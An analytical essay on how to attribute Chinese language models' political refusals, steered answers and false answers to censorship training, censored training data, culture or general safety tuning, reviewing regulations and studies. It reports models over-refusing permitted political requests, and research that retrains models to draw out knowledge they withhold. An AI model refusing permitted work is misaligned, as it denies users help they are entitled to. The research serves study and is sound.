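# Separating the effects of censorship training from those of training data and culture in Chinese language models

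## How Chinese models are made and regulated, and why the cause of their behaviour is disputed

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to what people type. Developers based in mainland China now make many of these models, referred to here as Chinese models regardless of the language people use them in. They tend to respond differently from other models to political questions, often by repeating official positions or refusing to answer, and sometimes by getting basic facts wrong. Observers usually attribute this to censorship, but it is less clear how much of the difference censorship explains and how it produces that difference.

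*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that Chinese models refused far more often than foreign ones. It also includes some of the odder answers. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who called for an end to single-party rule and was imprisoned by the Chinese government, one Chinese model replied that he was "a Japanese scientist" who had made a name in nuclear weapons and international politics.

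This error could have several causes. The developer may have trained the model to avoid discussing Liu, and that training may have made it produce nonsense. Censors may have removed so much about Liu from the Chinese web that the training data rarely mentioned him, so the model produced a guess. Or the model may simply have been poor, since language models often invent biographies of obscure people even without censorship. Pan and Xu note that such wrong answers can come from filtering or from ordinary invention where a model has little information. The wrong answer looks the same in each case, but the state's role ranges from direct to none.

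### From a body of text to a chat service

A language model learns from a body of text called the corpus. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). After each round, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the predictions slightly better. Nobody decides at this stage what the model should say about Liu Xiaobo. If the corpus has little about him, or only what state newspapers print, the model will learn little more than that. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during pretraining, and the checkpoint saved at the end is the base model.

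A base model continues text, and post-training turns it into a chat model, which behaves like an assistant. The developer first fine-tunes the base model on example questions with good answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produces answers, and a reward signal is used to make the preferred ones more likely. The reward signal is often built from human ratings.

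Developers also teach a model what to decline at this stage. In general safety tuning, companies in every country train their models not to help with weapons or fraud. Censorship training uses the same techniques to make a model refuse, or give approved answers, on topics that the Chinese state restricts. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing either one as a removable filter on a neutral core. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so a researcher cannot simply remove its effects, but can compare the model with its base model if the developer has published one.

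Chinese chat services do have filters, but these are separate software that companies add around the model to block content. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied these filters in five services: Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each question five times. They also decrypted the traffic between browser and server to compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

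Blocking happened at three points. Input checks stopped some questions, three of the services could also block around the web search that precedes an answer, and all five sometimes cut off an answer while sending it to the user. Of the 240 questions (80 in each of three languages), Baidu's service blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Input blocking was very consistent. For example, four of the services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" every time in both forms of Chinese. Output blocking was erratic, and only 29 of 349 cases recurred in all five runs. An output filter reacts to the words the model produces, which vary from run to run, so this inconsistency is expected.

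When asked who leads China, Qwen's model wrote an answer naming Xi Jinping and the server sent it, but the user saw a content security warning instead. Someone who saw only the screen would wrongly conclude that the model refuses to name the Chinese president. This mistake is harder to avoid with DeepSeek because its input block appears with no warning, and only the network traffic distinguishes it from a refusal the model has learned.

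A study of what training did to a model has to exclude the effects of the filters. The cleanest method is to download the weights and run them on one's own machines, because the open versions of these models lack the blocking mechanisms, as Ablove and colleagues note. Sending questions through a programming interface (an API) avoids the website, but the choice of service can still affect the answers. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a test of four Chinese models by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, used a service that routes questions to various hosting companies. Its author cautions that some hosts may add their own instructions or run altered versions, and that the same question can get different answers by different routes.

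Some of the behaviour remains when the filters are removed. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (early 2024), Yu compared answers from Chinese models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights, with answers from the same companies' China-facing services. Alibaba's and Baichuan's models were more liberal on Hugging Face, but DeepSeek's kept to the party line in both places. Yu suggested that DeepSeek's training data or its post-training might explain the difference, but could not tell which.

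### What the rules require

The main regulation is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and lists forbidden content, including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. The usual English translation omits the verb that governs this list. The verb phrase in the Chinese text is 不得生成 ("must not generate"), which on its face forbids producing the content, not just displaying it.

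Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities before entering the market. In practice, this means filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Pan and Xu cite CAC statistics showing that 238 services completed the filing in 2024, and CEIAS gives a total of 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it and correct the model by further training. Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a laboratory that develops a model but offers no such service.

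Two technical documents set out the actual tests. The first is TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and has been in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft it. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, lists the new standard as recommended rather than mandatory. That probably understates its importance, because TC260-003 already instructed providers to submit an assessment against its terms when they file, and the new standard supports the same filing process.

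Both documents have the provider build its own banks of test questions, and the numbers are the same in each.

| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | at most 5% refused |

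The provider also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with an update every week.

The 90% mark and the 5% ceiling on refusals belong to separate tests, although CEIAS describes them as parts of one 2,000-question test. The ceiling applies to the third question bank, which must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as harmless subjects such as geography and health. A model that declines everything political could pass the first test, since a refusal contains no forbidden content, but it would fail the third. To pass both, a model must answer political questions within approved limits.

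A note in GB/T 45654-2025 defines model-generated content as the model's own output, before any other processing. As written, the standard therefore requires a provider whose model falls short of 90% to change the model's weights rather than filter its output. It names two methods for doing so, safety fine-tuning on specially labelled data and reinforcement learning when monitoring finds a problem.

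The political share of the formal test may be small. The documents list 31 risks, and only three (subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism) are plainly about politics. At the required minimum of 50 questions each, these three account for 150 of the 2,000 questions. In practice, testing seems to be more demanding than the documents require. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model should decline, about half of which concerned political ideology and criticism of the party. The *Financial Times*, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, reported the same month that CAC officials were running batches of their own questions through the models of ByteDance, Alibaba,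 Moonshot and others. The published standards are therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the process knows exactly what a model must say to pass.

The rules also cover training data. Before collecting from a source, a provider must sample it, and may not use it if more than 5% of the material contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, a category that includes the political risks. Providers must then filter all the remaining data. In the assessment, at least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items must be clean, as must at least 98% of a larger sample checked by software. TC260-003 also barred training data from containing any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, but this clause does not appear in the training-data chapter of GB/T 45654-2025. According to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, the CAC's reviews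 also require companies to remove problematic information from training data.

It is hard to say how strictly companies follow this, but the regulator does check. Pan and Xu translate a report on a 2025 enforcement campaign in which the CAC credits Baichuan with dropping "questionable data sources" and tightening its rules for collecting web pages, and other companies with improving their blocking of politically sensitive content. State pressure can therefore affect the corpus, post-training and external filters of the same company in the same year.

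### Refusals, steered answers and false answers

The replies themselves come in different forms, and the causes do not produce them equally.

A refusal is a response that declines to answer. Most refusals contain a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", which makes them easy to count, so much of the evidence is about them.

A steered answer responds to the question but uses an official framing or leaves out key facts. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one model's answer was that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, with no mention of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. Another model's answer, to a question about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, rejected the premise on the ground that no official information in China described Wei that way. Steering can also appear in answers to questions that aren't about China.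 When CEIAS asked Kimi how Australia views the international order, the answer opened with Australia's commitment to peace and then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and its "community with a shared future for mankind".

A false answer asserts something untrue, such as that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist. This form gives the least evidence of its cause. A fixed apology suggests a rule, and a party slogan at least suggests a source, but an invented biography may only mean that the model lacked the information. Pan and Xu count denials of the premise, evasions and inventions all as "completely inaccurate", so their accuracy figures mix steered answers with false ones.

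### The rival explanations

Most people attribute the behaviour to censorship training. If they are right, the restriction should be weak or absent in the base model and appear in the chat model. It should also closely follow the Chinese state's list of sensitive topics, so a model that refuses to discuss a protest in Beijing should discuss a similar one in Paris. Researchers call the Paris question a matched question, meaning one that has the same form but concerns a place or topic the Chinese state does not restrict. The restriction should also hold in English, at least in recent models, because GB/T 45654-2025 requires the question banks to cover every language a service supports. The suppressed facts should often remain in the weights, because post-training mostly changes what a model will say and is not good at erasing what it has learned.

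A corpus effect is the part of a behaviour that comes from what the pretraining text contains or lacks. Pan and Xu point out that decades of deletion have left gaps in the Chinese-language web, notably on protests. State media make up much of what remains, and Fortune (2026) reports that a study in *Nature* found such media in AI training data. If this explanation is right, the base model should already have the problem, and it should be worse in Chinese than in English. American models should also show some of it, because they learn from the same Chinese pages. The problem should appear more as ignorance and official phrasing than as polite refusals, which a model is unlikely to learn from a raw corpus.

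Attributing a model's behaviour to its training data does not rule out state censorship as a cause. Censors removed material from the Chinese web before developers collected it, and developers may then have filtered the data again to comply with regulations. A base model would look much the same whether censors or the developer removed the material. The distinction matters for policy because web censorship affects anyone in the world who trains on Chinese text, while filtering for compliance affects only developers who answer to the CAC.

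Some of the difference may come from culture rather than politics. Chinese text comes from different platforms and literary traditions, with their own habits of humour, sarcasm and indirectness, so a model trained on it may seem evasive to a foreign reader when it is only being indirect. If so, the differences should also appear on harmless subjects, and should depend on the language of the text rather than the state's list of topics. Culture could explain a softer tone about leaders, but it is hard to see how it could explain a model giving someone the wrong nationality.

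Another possible cause is the developer, and Pan and Xu consider two versions of this explanation. Chinese companies may have had less computing power, money or expertise, in which case their models should fail on difficult questions of every kind, and the gap should close as they catch up. Or they may be building for customers who want different things from an assistant and may not rank political candour highly. The second explanation is harder to test, because a company will publish similar models whether it avoids politics because its customers do not care about the subject or because the regulator does.

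General safety tuning is the last candidate, and it most resembles censorship training because it happens at the same stage and uses the same methods. Cautious developers everywhere teach their models to avoid heated subjects. Fortune reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body, found that models from four American developers (Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) refused requests to criticise a government more than twice as often when the country restricts political speech, although no Chinese regulator trained those models. If ordinary caution also explains the Chinese case, Chinese models should refuse matched questions about as often as sensitive ones, and Western models should refuse many of the same questions.

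In China, tuning for political censorship and tuning for ordinary safety are mixed by design. The official list of risks includes subversion and separatism alongside pornography, gender discrimination and breaches of privacy, and developers may use one set of labelled data for all of them. The Diplomat (2025) describes a Chinese safety assessment with a category for "politically sensitive" issues, including territorial sovereignty, important historical issues and religion. So when a developer says it did "safety" training, outsiders can hardly tell which kind it was.

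Matched questions can help here, but censorship training may also affect answers to the control questions. CEIAS found that Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question concerned. If censorship training caused this, a simple comparison of matched questions will underestimate its effect. The wording of the answers gives some evidence of the cause. General safety tuning might well make a model decline to discuss Estonia's human rights record, but it is unlikely to make the model recite Chinese foreign policy.

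These explanations can all be partly true. Pan and Xu say this of their own data, which are observational and cannot show that regulation caused anything. The explanations also make overlapping predictions. If a model holds back more in Chinese than in English, that is about equally consistent with a censored corpus and with a developer having written most of the censorship examples in Chinese. The reply about Liu Xiaobo would read the same whether the model had never learned who Liu was or had learned it in pretraining and was later trained not to say so. The base model's continuation of a sentence about Liu would have been some evidence of which had happened.

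## What it means to attribute a behaviour to censorship training

To say that censorship training made a model refuse a question is to say that the model would have answered if its developer had left that training out. The claim compares the released model with one that doesn't exist. To build the missing model, the developer would start from the same base model and repeat the same post-training, with the same coding examples, cooking advice and refusals to help with weapons, but would omit everything meant to restrict political content. The effect of censorship training is the difference in behaviour between the two:

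effect = refusal rate with the political restrictions in post-training − refusal rate without them

The same definition works for steered and false answers, though the size of the effect may differ for each.

Statisticians call the two results potential outcomes. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. It defined the effect of training on a passage as how well the model predicts the passage after that training, minus how well it would have predicted the passage had it never seen it. For any given model, researchers can observe only the first result and have to estimate the second from something comparable, such as passages held out of training. Studies of Chinese models face the same problem, and they differ mainly in what they use as a substitute for the same model without censorship training.

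The comparison model is one whose training omits the restricted examples. If a developer instead replaced each one with a frank answer on the same topic, the model would be trained in candour, and comparing it with the released model would exaggerate the effect of the censorship training.

Chance also affects how a model behaves after fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned the same models on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. A difference between a single pair of models may therefore be partly noise, and a careful experiment would train several of each kind with different seeds.

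### Training, state and intent

The effect of censorship training is only part of the Chinese state's influence on a model, because the state also shapes the training corpus. The state's total effect is the difference between today's model and the one the same company would have built in a China that neither shaped the corpus nor required censorship training.

Whether to hold the corpus fixed therefore depends on the question. In a study of censorship training, the corpus is a confounder, because companies that do censorship training also tend to train on a lot of Chinese text, which affects a model's behaviour by itself. A comparison of Chinese and American models changes both at once, and the remedy is to hold the corpus fixed. In a study of the state's total effect, the censored part of the corpus is one of the pathways by which the state influences the model, so holding it fixed would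 remove part of the effect being measured.

Chinese state influence explains only some of the differences between Chinese and English training text, since Chinese text would differ from English text under any government. American models also learn from some of the same pages as Chinese models, so comparing Chinese and American models may not reveal whatever influence the state has on both.

Neither quantity measures what the developer intended. A company may try to train a model to refuse and fail, or its model may refuse when the company never intended it to. Pan and Xu note that the environment that shapes a corpus can also shape learning from human feedback, so a rater might mark down a frank answer about Tibet without being told to.

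*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese models refused 42% of requests for help with criticising a government, even though the requests involved no organising of other people. Developers might be making their models refuse too much because the regulator punishes them for refusing too little but not for refusing too much. General safety tuning might also be causing refusals on political topics, or the training data might be responsible. Liu and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they observed the models' behaviour and not the companies' decisions.

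Access to a model's internals is not enough to establish that a behaviour was intended. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) caution in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that comparing a base model with its chat version cannot distinguish a behaviour that someone installed on purpose from any other result of post-training. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as company documents or the regulator's reports.

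### Subtracting the control questions

A common substitute for the missing model is a Western one. A plain comparison then mixes censorship training with every other difference between the two models, including how cautious each is in general. Difference-in-differences removes part of this mixture by putting control questions to both models as well:

estimate = (Chinese rate − Western rate, on sensitive questions) − (Chinese rate − Western rate, on control questions)

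In an invented example, a Chinese model refuses 36% of sensitive questions and 6% of control questions, while a Western model refuses 2% and 1%. The gap between the models is 34 points on sensitive questions and 5 points on control questions, so the estimate is 34 − 5 = 29 points. If the Chinese model has a general tendency to refuse that adds 5 points to its refusal rate on every subject, the subtraction removes those 5 points.

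The 29 points measure censorship training only if, without that training, the two models would also have differed by 5 points on the sensitive questions. Epidemiologists make similar comparisons using negative control outcomes, which the treatment cannot affect, so any difference in them points to another cause. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a hidden cause need not affect the control outcome and the outcome of interest equally, so a small bias in one may accompany a large bias in the other.

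The corpus is a hidden cause of this kind because Chinese censors delete pages about protests and dissidents but not pages about rivers. A model trained on what remains will know less than other models about the sensitive topics, but about as much about the control topics. This ignorance can easily be counted as refusal, since Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases includes the Chinese for "I do not know". Suppose that in the invented example it adds 12 points to the Chinese model's refusals on sensitive questions and nothing on control questions. The estimate is still 29 points, but censorship training accounts for only 17 of them.

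Researchers have nevertheless used such results to argue against the corpus explanation. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese and two Western models that can describe pictures. The Chinese models gave steered answers to 18.38% of politically sensitive images and 3.54% of benign ones, compared with 5.92% and 0.37% for the Western models. This gives a difference-in-differences of 9.28 points. When a second language model graded the same answers, the estimate fell to 4.70 points and was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues argue that a general difference in training data would shift answers on benign and sensitive topics alike. That is a reasonable assumption if the corpora differ only in general ways, but not if censors have edited the Chinese corpus topic by topic.

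Pan and Xu's control questions have the same weakness. They checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information on each of their 30 less sensitive topics. This is a sensible way to find topics that the state permits, but it also selects topics on which the Chinese web has no gap, where one would expect any effect of missing text to vanish.

The subtraction also assumes that caution adds a fixed number of percentage points to the refusal rate, but it might multiply the rate instead. In the invented example, the Chinese model refuses six times as many control questions as the Western one. Six times the Western rate on sensitive questions is 12%, which would leave 24 points to explain instead of 29. The choice can matter more with real data. In Yang and colleagues' study, the Chinese models steered about three times as often as the Western ones on sensitive images and more than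 nine times as often on benign ones, so the effect appears to reverse, with a larger relative gap on benign images. Yang and colleagues avoid the ratio because the Western figure for benign images rests on only two steered answers. That is a good reason, but it also means the control images provide little information about the Western models.

Another problem is the small number of models. Liu and colleagues gave four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation, and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. These controls are aimed directly at general safety tuning. The design amounts to a regression:

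refusal = α + γ(Chinese) + δ(political) + β(Chinese × political) + error

Here α is the American models' refusal rate on non-political requests, γ is the gap between the two groups on those requests, and δ is the extra refusal that political requests attract from American models. β is the difference-in-differences, estimated at 18.4 points. To see how easily chance could produce this, Liu and colleagues tried all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models "Chinese". About a quarter of them gave a result at least as large (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, two permissive American models, the estimate was −0.9 points. Asking more questions would not have resolved this uncertainty, because the comparison is between developers and there were only eight models.

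### Crossing the corpus with the post-training

To separate the effects of the corpus from those of post-training, a study has to vary the two independently. The simplest design needs four models, one for each combination of a Chinese or Western corpus with Chinese or Western post-training. The refusal rates in this table are invented.

| | Chinese post-training | Western post-training | Effect of post-training |
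|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese corpus | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| Western corpus | 25% | 2% | 23 points |
| Effect of corpus | 15 points | 6 points | Interaction: 9 points |

Chinese post-training raises refusals by 32 points on a Chinese corpus but by only 23 on a Western one. Similarly, the Chinese corpus raises refusals by 15 points with Chinese post-training but by only 6 without it. The 9-point difference in both comparisons is the interaction, the extra refusal that appears only when the Chinese corpus and Chinese post-training occur together. It could arise, for example, if it is easier to train a model to refuse questions about a topic when its corpus contains little about that topic.

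An ordinary comparison of a Chinese model with a Western one covers only two of the four combinations, the 40% and the 2%. Of the 38 points between them, 23 come from post-training alone, 6 from the corpus alone and 9 from the interaction. The shares of the gap explained by each cause therefore need not add up to 100%. Giving the Chinese model Western post-training would lower its refusals by 32 points, and giving it a Western corpus would lower them by 15. These add up to 47 points, more than the whole gap, because both include the 9-point interaction.

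The 32-point figure measures what Chinese post-training did to an existing Chinese model, and the 23-point figure estimates what it would do to an American company's base model. Both figures still include the effect of general safety tuning, so a full study would also put control questions to all four models. If Chinese post-training also raised refusals of control questions by 4 points on the Chinese corpus, subtracting that rise would leave 28 of the 32 points. The corpus cannot distort this estimate as it distorts a comparison between countries, because the two models share it.

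Itzhak and colleagues ran such an experiment, which they call cross-tuning, on cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two open base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instructions and answers, using three random seeds for every combination. The resulting models' biases were more alike when they shared a base model than when they shared fine-tuning data. The same may not hold for censorship, because censorship training targets the behaviour being studied, whereas neither set of instructions was written to change cognitive biases. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the result can't be attributed to their pretraining corpora alone. Pretraining one architecture on two corpora would fix this, but Itzhak and colleagues call it "costly and unrealistic".

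Researchers who study censorship mostly have to fill the table with models that companies have already released, and none fits its category exactly. Chat models such as Qwen and DeepSeek represent the combination of a Chinese corpus and Chinese post-training, but their corpora also contain a lot of English, and their developers don't publish the full contents.

Chinese models retrained abroad are the closest thing to models with a Chinese corpus and Western post-training. But a "decensored" model has usually been through Chinese post-training first, and some of its effects may survive. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which refusals in line with party policy persisted in decensored versions. Those refusals could come from the corpus or be left over from the original post-training. The retraining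 may also aim for candour on the banned topics, which would make the model refuse less than it would after ordinary Western post-training.

The closest example of a Western corpus with Chinese post-training is a distilled model, such as a version of Meta's Llama trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1. Casademunt and colleagues found that one such model stated falsehoods much less often than R1 itself, and *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in R1, also reports that the censorship transfers imperfectly. This might mean that the corpus matters. But training on R1's answers differs from going through R1's own training, and if few of those answers concerned Chinese politics, Llama had few examples of censorship to learn from.

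GPT-4o and the original Llama have Western training data and Western post-training, but they are not a neutral baseline. Their training data can include Chinese state media, and Western post-training may also make models cautious about China. In Liu and colleagues' tests, American models refused 22.9% of requests for help with lawful political activity in China, but none of the same requests about a democracy.

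### Missing and withheld knowledge

Knowledge is missing if the model never learned it, and withheld if the weights contain it but the model leaves it out when asked in the ordinary way. Refusal rates cannot distinguish missing from withheld knowledge. Gaps in the corpus produce missing knowledge, while censorship training mostly produces withheld knowledge, so the distinction helps to separate these causes even when a researcher has only the finished model.

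Withheld knowledge and missing knowledge need different tests. To show that knowledge is withheld, a researcher tries to bring it out by asking in another way or by retraining the model on unrelated material. If the model then produces the fact, and neither the question nor the retraining supplied it, the knowledge was being withheld. If the model doesn't produce it, the model may lack the knowledge or the method may be too weak. Showing that knowledge is missing therefore takes other evidence, such as a base model that cannot complete simple sentences about the subject, or a corpus that hardly mentions it.

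Casademunt and colleagues tested for withheld knowledge with 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics and a list of more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. Over ten ordinary answers to each question, one small Qwen3 model gave 26% of the facts. After further training that included nothing about the sensitive topics, it gave 73%. That training could not have taught it the additional facts, so it must have learned them earlier. The model may never have learned the other 27%, or may still have been withholding them. Some may be details that a model of its size would often lack, since the list came from an American model's answers.

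These percentages do not measure how much Chinese models have learned about censored subjects in general. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that Qwen sometimes answered truthfully over questions that it always refused, which favours subjects the model has learned about.

Even if a model knows facts that it leaves out of its answers, censorship training may not be the cause. If the training corpus contains a hundred official accounts of an event for every independent one, the model may learn both and give the official one by default. Recovering the omitted facts from the model shows that the corpus included them, but the official version may still have been far more common.

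The same distinction applies to abilities. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models refused requests for mild political criticism because they could not tell it from a call to organise. They asked the models, in Chinese, to classify such requests instead of helping with them. Three models never refused this task, and they correctly labelled the criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. Inability is therefore an unlikely explanation for the refusals, although these were measured in English, so the two results are not fully comparable.

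Missing knowledge can also hide the effect of censorship training. Yang and colleagues found that the models gave steered answers 36.5% of the time when the prompt named a sensitive subject in text, and 9.8% of the time when it showed a picture of the same subject without naming it. They point out that a model cannot reframe a subject it does not recognise. A low rate of steered answers may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge rather than openness, and a newer model may steer more often because it recognises more subjects, even if its developer has not changed the censorship training.

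## Asking Chinese and Western models the same questions

The simplest way to look for the effects of censorship training is to ask Chinese and Western models the same questions and compare their replies. Pan and Xu did this with nine models and 145 questions about Chinese politics, and used the same data to test several explanations other than censorship.

### What Pan and Xu asked and found

Pan and Xu wrote the questions in Chinese in June 2023 and translated them into English. Nearly all are requests to "tell me about" a person, event, organisation or law. The topics came from three sources: events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before blocking the whole edition in 2015. They range from world-famous topics, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the Dalai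 Lama, to obscure ones, such as a 2013 protest in a village in Xiamen.

Four of the models were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The other five were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2, and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. Pan and Xu held 100 conversations with each model (fewer with Ernie Bot at some settings), asking every question once per conversation, in random order.

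The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" and applying a 100-character length limit. This method agreed with human and AI graders more than 90% of the time. They called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. This measure agreed with human judgement 83% of the time. They did not apply it to Llama 2, which sometimes answered Chinese questions in English.

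The table shows the results for questions in Chinese. A range means that Pan and Xu ran the model at several temperature settings, which control how much its answers vary.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Average length, leaving out refusals (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2% | 8.3% | 337 |
| DeepSeek | 36.5% | 21.5–22.6% | 386–425 |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 17.7% | 244–251 |
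| ChatGLM | 10% | 8.6% | 447 |
| Llama 2, uncensored | 2.8% | – | 328 |
| GPT-4 | 1.6–2.4% | 10.0–10.7% | 382–390 |
| Llama 2 | 1.3% | – | 318 |
| GPT-4o | 0–0.1% | 7.8–8.0% | 965–998 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6.2–7.1% | 513–518 |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one. The accuracy results are less clear, because only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot stand out. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong slightly less often than GPT-4, and their error rates do not differ significantly from GPT-3.5's. But BaiChuan refused 60% of questions, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. If the percentages are shares of all replies, as they appear to be, BaiChuan was completely wrong on about a fifth of the questions it answered, and DeepSeek on about a third.

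Pan and Xu also report that the Chinese models gave shorter answers than the American models, even when refusals are excluded. The difference depends heavily on GPT-4o, whose answers were almost twice as long as any other model's. Without GPT-4o, the Chinese models' answers average about 360 characters and the American models' about 390.

### Testing the other explanations

If Chinese companies just had weaker technology, their models should also do badly on topics the state permits. Pan and Xu therefore picked 30 less sensitive questions from the 145. These cover leaders such as Mao Zedong and Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and laws on charities and domestic violence. The Chinese models refused these far less often, and the gap between the two groups of models shrank. The published comparison understates the contrast because it compares the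 30 questions with all 145, including those 30. For example, if DeepSeek refused none of the 30, it must have refused about 46% of the other 115.

This is good evidence against a general weakness or a general habit of refusing. The lengths of DeepSeek's answers support the same conclusion. They averaged about 590 characters on the 30 less sensitive questions, longer than GPT-3.5's, but only about 405 over the full set, even leaving out refusals. GPT-3.5's answers were nearly as long on the full set as on the 30. DeepSeek was also the most advanced Chinese model in the study, yet it refused more and made more errors than ChatGLM had in 2023. If poor technology were the cause, one would expect DeepSeek to have refused less and made fewer errors.

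The 30 questions are weaker evidence against the market explanation, because a company whose customers dislike political arguments has a commercial reason to avoid discussing Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, but no such reason to avoid discussing the charity law.

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese training text explains the gap by comparing each model's refusals in Chinese and in English. The exception was Ernie Bot, which they asked only in Chinese. The models refused more in Chinese, as expected if Chinese training text increases refusals, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. GPT-4o refused almost no questions even in Chinese, so asking in Chinese does not by itself produce a refusal rate like DeepSeek's.

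A model's Chinese training can still influence its answers when the questions are in English. The model can draw on what it learned from Chinese text, and Chinese rules require developers to filter all of their training data. Censorship training can also carry over from one language to another. A small difference between a model's Chinese and English answers is therefore possible even if its training data, its censorship training, or both have a large effect.

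The wording of some questions also changes in translation. One question uses "June Fourth incident" (六四事件) in Chinese but "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. Another uses "internet commentators" in Chinese but "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post in support of the government, in English. Some of the difference between the Chinese and English results may come from these changes in wording.

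Pan and Xu's remaining evidence is about timing. They tested a version of ChatGLM from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less than the Chinese models released afterwards. American models changed little over the same period. Pan and Xu treat this as only suggestive, because ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain why it was more open. The two explanations cannot be separated with only one early model. Later audits, described below, also found relatively open models from Zhipu, the company behind ChatGLM, long after the rules took effect, so the developer is a more likely explanation than the date.

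### What the comparison leaves open

None of these tests rules out a gap in the Chinese corpus on only the sensitive topics, because the 30 less sensitive questions all concern topics that the Chinese web covers. The pattern of refusals does not rule it out either. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and rarely refused questions about leaders and policies. A developer trying to satisfy the regulator might well produce this pattern, but so might a corpus from which censors had deleted mainly material about protests.

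The less sensitive topics, such as Mao, Deng Xiaoping and Chiang Kai-shek, are also more famous. The more sensitive ones include the death of a village leader in Zhejiang and a lead-poisoning protest in Jiangsu. A model with patchy knowledge would do worse on the more sensitive topics even if no one had censored them.

Pan and Xu have published their data, so researchers could count replies of "I do not know" separately from "I cannot" to estimate roughly how many refusals were admissions of ignorance. In an example from outside the 145 questions, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao. Missing training text is an unlikely cause, since the Chinese web probably has pages about visiting the Great Wall.

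General safety tuning may also contribute, because many of the sensitive questions use heated words such as "crackdown" and "forced demolition", while most of the less sensitive ones are neutral. Pan and Xu acknowledge that wording can matter, and that a model might treat Ai Weiwei differently if a question calls him a "pro-democracy activist" rather than an "artist". They also queried the models through APIs, which can have their own filters, so some refusals may not come from the models' weights.

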